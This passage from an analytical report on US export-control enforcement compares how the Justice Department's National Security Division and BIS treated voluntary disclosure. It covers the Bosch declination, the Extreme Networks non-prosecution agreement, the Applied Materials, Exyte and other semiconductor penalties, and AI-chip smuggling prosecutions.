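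- **Universities Space Research Association (2025).** An employee of this nonprofit, Jonathan Soong, had pleaded guilty in 2023 over a scheme to send sensitive aeronautics software to a Chinese university, as Mondaq's *Voluntary Disclosure of Export Control Violations Is Critical for Settling Criminal Liability* recounts. NSD declined to prosecute the association.
- **White Deer and Unicat (2025).** White Deer, a private equity firm, had recently acquired Unicat, which admitted to illegally selling catalysts for oil refining and steel production to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba. NSD declined to prosecute White Deer and gave Unicat an NPA.

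Fagell and colleagues argue that an ordinary exporter can learn little from these cases. MilliporeSigma and the space research association were closer to victims than perpetrators, gained nothing from the violations and posed relatively low national security risks. SAP and Unicat were more typical, but NSD did not explain how it weighed the aggravating factors.

They are right about the declinations. None went to a business that had profited from its own violations; White Deer got one as the buyer of the company responsible. But the two NPAs are more informative than the lawyers suggest, because they show that NSD did not treat sales to Iran alone as ruling out the presumed outcome, even when the company had made millions from them. That outcome depended on the absence of serious aggravating factors, so NSD would probably have to decline similar cases under the CEP if it judged those factors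 the same way. Fagell and colleagues warn that it might now judge them more harshly.

Four cases are also too few to support a firm prediction. The companies that came forward may have been those most likely to receive leniency, and none of the four cases involved advanced chips.

The CEP could make future cases somewhat more informative, because it requires prosecutors to explain in their agreements why a company received a particular amount of cooperation credit. But that explanation need not show how they weighed the seriousness of the offense, which is what Fagell and colleagues most want to know.

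### The first outcomes under the new policy

NSD issued its first declination under the CEP in June 2026, to the German engineering company Bosch. On October 27 it reached its first "near-miss" agreement, with Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment. The CEP provides these agreements for companies that narrowly fail to qualify for a declination.

Between 2018 and 2022, Extreme's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missile systems whose owner was under US sanctions. Employees in Russia allegedly hid the customer's identity from Extreme's compliance staff. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) explains why the company did not receive a declination. Extreme investigated a whistleblower's report it received in April 2022, then reopened the investigation after further allegations.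 In October a journalist contacted the company with evidence that the violations might have been willful, and Extreme told the National Security Division only days before the article came out.

NSD decided that this was too late to count as a voluntary disclosure, but it gave Extreme credit for its earlier investigations, for producing nearly 400,000 documents and for closing the Russian subsidiary. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions, separately fined the company about $1.5 million. Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026), a blog post on the settlement, reports that Treasury treated the case as voluntarily self-disclosed. A company can therefore get disclosure credit from a regulator but not from prosecutors for the same conduct.

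Under the NPA, Extreme agreed to pay a fine of $487,861 and forfeit the same amount. If prosecutors treated the forfeited sum as the company's gain, the fine is exactly half the legal maximum, which is twice the gain. They may therefore have applied the CEP's smallest discount to that maximum, using it in place of the missing Guidelines range. The agreement runs for three years, although such agreements should be shorter under the CEP.

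The outcome suggests that NSD may decline to prosecute even when the buyer makes weapons for the Russian army. But the sales brought in less than $500,000, and a small group of employees at an acquired subsidiary was responsible. A company whose senior managers had knowingly approved a large illegal sale could not count on the same treatment.

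## How were the policies applied in semiconductor and AI chip cases?

Between 2023 and 2026, BIS fined at least seven companies for supplying chips, chipmaking goods or other electronics to restricted Chinese buyers. The fines ranged from 3% of the value of the goods to more than 400%. Companies that disclosed their violations generally paid a smaller percentage, but disclosure explains only part of the difference.

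Most of the goods went to two groups on the Entity List: the electronics company Huawei and China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC.

| Company and date | Goods and recipient | Value | Disclosed? | BIS penalty (share of value) | Criminal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 (old guidelines) | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | Not known to have | $300 million (27%) | No public charges |
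| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Chip wafers to a SMIC affiliate | $17.1 million | Yes | $500,000 (3%) | No public charges |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | About $45 million | No | $95 million (about 210%) | Guilty plea |
| Exyte, January 2026 | Factory instruments to SMIC | $2.85 million | Yes | $1.5 million (53%) | No public charges |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC | $126 million | Not known to have | $252.5 million (200%) | Investigation closed without action |
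| Coastal PVA, April 2026 | Wafer-cleaning brushes to SMIC | $400,088 | Apparently not | $1.7 million, suspended (425%) | No public charges |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4 million | Yes | $36.2 million (50%) | Declination |

Only Seagate's settlement clearly falls under the old penalty guidelines. GlobalFoundries settled about six weeks after the new ones took effect in September 2024, and it is unclear which version BIS used.

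### How US law reached Bosch's German sensors

Two German subsidiaries of Bosch sold Huawei foreign-made sensors for phones and cars, along with automotive software. They needed US licenses because of the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to some foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment. Since August 2020, a version aimed at Huawei has covered an item if the plant that makes it, or a major component of that plant, is a direct product of certain US technology or software, and the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction.

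BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces three such links. For nine of the eleven sensor models, the link was a machine in Germany that deposits thin layers of material on silicon wafers. The machine came from a non-US company but was a product of controlled US technology or software. For the other two models, a contract manufacturer had used equipment of this kind to make a chip inside the sensor. The software was covered because Bosch had tested it on microcontrollers that were products of US technology or software. BIS considers any of the specified equipment essential if a company uses it at any stage of production, including testing.

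The sensors and software were themselves classified as EAR99, the least restricted category. In August 2020, a compliance employee in Germany told managers that they needed no license if the products contained less than 25% US content. The employee had confused the foreign direct product rule with the *de minimis* rule, which does depend on how much controlled US content a product contains.

Bosch relied on this advice for four years despite several warnings:

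- **September 2020.** A company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch told it to assume that the rule applied. Bosch's own US compliance staff also asked about its production equipment, but a senior manager at the sensor subsidiary replied that the team was too busy.
- **February 2021.** The supplier of the wafer machines asked for a certificate that Bosch would not use them to make products for Huawei. One compliance employee gave correct advice, but factory staff signed after the same manager sent them the mistaken email from 2020.
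- **June 2023.** A prospective supplier said Bosch could not sell products containing its chips to Huawei without authorization, and cited the Seagate fine. The subsidiary's managing director responded that this made the company an unsuitable supplier.

Axelrod had wanted public penalties to teach other exporters what BIS was pursuing. Bosch's prospective supplier learned from the Seagate fine and passed the lesson on to Bosch, but Bosch kept shipping for another 15 months. BIS's list of shipments shows that about two-thirds of the sales by value took place after May 2023.

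### What disclosure was worth to Bosch

Bosch admitted 109 violations and agreed to pay $36,184,680, half the value of the transactions. That is the maximum base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case, so LexBlog (2026) infers that BIS put Bosch in that category. The inference is probably right, but BIS did not say in the order whether the case was egregious.

*DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine as reflecting "substantial mitigation", which is true relative to the $72.4 million ceiling for an undisclosed violation. But if BIS considered the case non-egregious, Bosch received no net reduction below the ceiling for a disclosed violation, even though it had cooperated fully and added 66 compliance employees. The missed warnings may have canceled out the credit for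 those steps.

The old guidelines would have produced a much smaller fine. They capped the base penalty at $125,000 per disclosed violation and also limited it to half the value of each transaction, as Shearman & Sterling (2023) explained. The cap alone would allow about $13.6 million for Bosch's 109 disclosed violations, but many of its shipments were too small to reach the cap. Applying both limits to each shipment gives a base penalty of about $7.6 million, roughly a fifth of what Bosch paid.

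Bosch made about $11.4 million in pre-tax profit on the sales, so a $7.6 million fine would have left it with a gain unless the Justice Department also took the profit. This supports BIS's argument that the caps were too low to deter large violations.

All but two of the 109 shipments took place before the new guidelines took effect. BIS therefore seems to apply the guidelines in force when it settles a case, not when the violation occurred. A company that chose not to disclose a large violation before September 2024 because it expected a small fine can't rely on the old caps now.

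### Why the Justice Department declined to prosecute

The National Security Division declined to prosecute Bosch on the condition that it give up its $11,430,098 profit. According to the letter to Bosch's lawyers from the Department of Justice (2026), prosecutors counted $7,829,069 of Bosch's payment to BIS toward that sum. BIS counted the remaining $3,601,029 toward its own fine. Bosch therefore paid $36.2 million in all, rather than the $47.6 million it would have paid without these credits.

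In the letter, prosecutors credited Bosch with cooperating, fixing its compliance program, and disclosing while its internal investigation was still under way. They also considered the BIS fine an adequate regulatory remedy. The letter does not protect individuals, and prosecutors can reopen the investigation if new information changes their assessment.

The case is a weak test of how lenient the Corporate Enforcement Policy is, because it is not clear that Bosch committed a crime. The letter attributes to Bosch the view that the violations were not willful, and prosecutors decided "not to investigate further" without making a finding on that question. Rosenbaum and colleagues, however, state Bosch's view as fact. A declination for a company whose managers clearly knew the sales were illegal would be a stronger test.

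### Applied Materials and the statutory maximum

Applied Materials, a California company, makes ion implanters, which are used to manufacture chips. In spring 2020, it began planning to move part of its production of the machines to South Korea in case the United States restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. On September 25, BIS informed the company by letter that it now needed a license to supply SMIC with certain items, including ion implanters. The next day, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea."

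According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company then partly built the equipment in Massachusetts and shipped it to South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. Workers there assembled and tested most of the modules, and the company sent the equipment on to SMIC. Some modules were only stored in South Korea. Meanwhile, the company was applying for licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts, and it worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors if BIS took too long. It stood to lose between $112 million and $150 million a year in ion implanter revenue.

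The company's trade staff thought the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Substantial transformation is a customs law concept that does not appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the equipment was still American and counted 56 violations, including two attempts.

The fine of $252,500,300 was twice the value of the equipment, the most the law allows. BIS also imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it on condition that the company pay on time and complete two audits. BIS said the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments had left the company.

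Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes "evidence of active evasion", while Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. BIS also called it a misunderstanding in its order, but the facts it set out show that the company sped up the Korean route because it feared it would not get licenses in time. The company may have sincerely believed its reading of the rules and still adopted it because it was convenient.

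Applied Materials received grand jury subpoenas, but it said in February 2026 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action, as Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters. Bosch and Applied Materials both avoided prosecution, although only Bosch is known to have disclosed its violations. Disclosure allowed Bosch to qualify for a formal declination, but companies can avoid charges without a declination when prosecutors doubt they can prove willfulness.

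It is not publicly confirmed whether Applied Materials disclosed its conduct. It probably did not, or did so too late to earn credit, because timely disclosure should have halved the maximum base penalty.

### How much of the difference does disclosure explain?

Applied Materials paid four times as much as Bosch as a share of the transaction value. Disclosure can account for a factor of two, and an egregious classification probably accounts for the rest. BIS could also have reached the maximum penalty in a non-egregious case by increasing the base penalty for aggravating factors. If Applied Materials had disclosed and BIS had still considered the case egregious, the base penalty could have been as high as $126 million.

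Several facts could explain why BIS treated the two companies differently. Applied Materials sold chipmaking equipment and had received a letter from BIS about its customer, SMIC. It then changed how it made the equipment to keep supplying SMIC. Bosch sold low-technology sensors and misunderstood a difficult rule, although it ignored more outside warnings than Applied Materials did.

The Cadence case involved both undisclosed violations and willful conduct. The company, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to violate export controls. Employees had supplied a Chinese military university through a front organization. Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties as well as the $95 million BIS fine. After the agencies credited some payments against others, the total was about $140 million, or about three times the value of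 the sales.

The case of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, is the best example for companies that worry disclosure will still lead to a fine. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, Exyte's Chinese affiliate arranged for local suppliers to deliver flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other instruments to a SMIC factory in Beijing. The affiliate knew who the customer was but did not realize that deliveries within China could require a US license. All the goods were EAR99. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company for “Causing” EAR99-Related* (2026) emphasizes that BIS charged Exyte with "causing" the violations even though third parties had carried out the transfers.

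Exyte investigated, disclosed the transfers and improved its compliance program. It still paid $1.5 million, slightly more than half the value of the goods. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concludes that disclosure can reduce the risk of a fine in sensitive cases involving China but does not always eliminate it. The payment was about $75,000 above the ceiling on the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case, so BIS must either have added to the base penalty or considered the conduct egregious.

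Exyte fared better than Coastal PVA, however. Coastal, a small California company, sold EAR99 brushes for cleaning wafers to two SMIC companies, one of which was also Exyte's customer. Like Exyte, Coastal said it had not known about the license requirement. According to a passage from the BIS case quoted by Kharon, a research firm, a Coastal executive gave this explanation after BIS had sent an inquiry, which suggests that BIS found the violations first.

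BIS fined Coastal $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the brushes. The fine could exceed twice their value because the fixed sum in the statutory maximum applies to each violation. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology To Parties* (2026), BIS suspended the fine for a year because Coastal had shown limited ability to pay. BIS also required compliance training and an internal audit, and Coastal must report any further violations the audit finds.

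This is the closest available comparison between a company that disclosed and one that apparently did not, because the goods, customers and explanations were so similar. It still overstates the benefit of disclosure because Coastal's smaller sales made the fixed sum more important. According to BIS, Coastal also had no formal compliance policies.

GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, disclosed 74 shipments worth $17.1 million to a packaging company affiliated with SMIC. BIS attributed the shipments to a data-entry error and fined GlobalFoundries 3% of their value, compared with 53% for Exyte. Both companies had disclosed their violations, so disclosure doesn't explain the gap. A clerical error is easier to excuse than a compliance program that overlooked a whole type of transaction, as Exyte's had. BIS's leadership also changed between the two settlements, and the new leaders may be tougher.

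Seagate does not fit the pattern, because it paid a smaller share of the value of the transactions than Bosch or Exyte even though it is not known to have disclosed its violations. Its $300 million fine is still the largest standalone penalty in BIS's history. BIS charged the company with 429 violations, so under the old guidelines the base penalty for undisclosed, non-egregious violations could not have exceeded about $107 million. The larger fine suggests that BIS considered the case egregious. But BIS settled for much less than twice the value of the hard drives, which was about $2.2 billion.

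These seven cases cannot show the average benefit of disclosing, because they include only companies that BIS fined. The table leaves out companies that disclosed and received a warning letter, and companies that did not disclose and were never caught. The cases also don't bind BIS. Under its penalty guidelines, companies have no right to particular settlement terms, whatever OEE agreed to in earlier cases.

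### AI chip smuggling in Texas and Florida

In February 2026, Peters told Congress that federal prosecutors in southern Texas and central Florida had recently brought cases over smuggled AI chips. Most of the accused were individuals who had allegedly used small companies or fronts.

In the Texas investigation, Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide the contents and destination of the shipments. Prosecutors charged two other men separately, alleging that people working with one of them had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

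In the Florida case, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The defendants allegedly bought chips through a Tampa company that presented itself as a real estate business. According to the indictment, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China, and law enforcement stopped two later shipments of more advanced equipment.

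Disclosure policies offer little to people like these. If a company exists to smuggle chips, its owner has no legitimate business to protect by confessing. As the terms of Bosch's letter illustrate, a declination would require the company to give up its profits without protecting the owner, who could still go to prison. Individuals can seek leniency by pleading guilty and cooperating, but that process is separate from corporate self-disclosure.

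The policies matter more for the legitimate businesses around a smuggling network, such as server makers, distributors, data center operators and freight companies. One of these businesses may notice that a new customer with no data center is ordering hundreds of chips, and reporting the customer could earn the business credit with BIS. A business that discovers it has already supplied a smuggler has to decide whether to disclose its own part.

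Exyte's case is relevant because BIS held the company responsible for transfers that others carried out. But Exyte's affiliate knew the goods were going to SMIC, whereas a distributor may have believed a smuggler's false story. The more warning signs the distributor ignored, the weaker that defense would be.

### Inquiries into larger companies

An investigation of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, raises the same question of knowledge on a much larger scale. In October 2024, TSMC contacted the Commerce Department after researchers found one of its chips in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese customer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In April 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, though the report does not establish that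 TSMC broke the law.

The version of the foreign direct product rule that applied to Bosch covers a sale only if the seller knows that Huawei is involved. Bosch knew who its customer was, but TSMC could argue that it had been deceived. That argument might fail, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that Huawei is involved.

It is also unclear whether TSMC's contact with the Commerce Department would count as a voluntary self-disclosure. The answer could greatly affect the size of any fine. A $1 billion fine would imply sales of about $500 million at the statutory maximum for large transactions, but about $2 billion at the rate Bosch paid.

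The Justice and Commerce Departments have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. As with TSMC, an investigation does not establish a violation.
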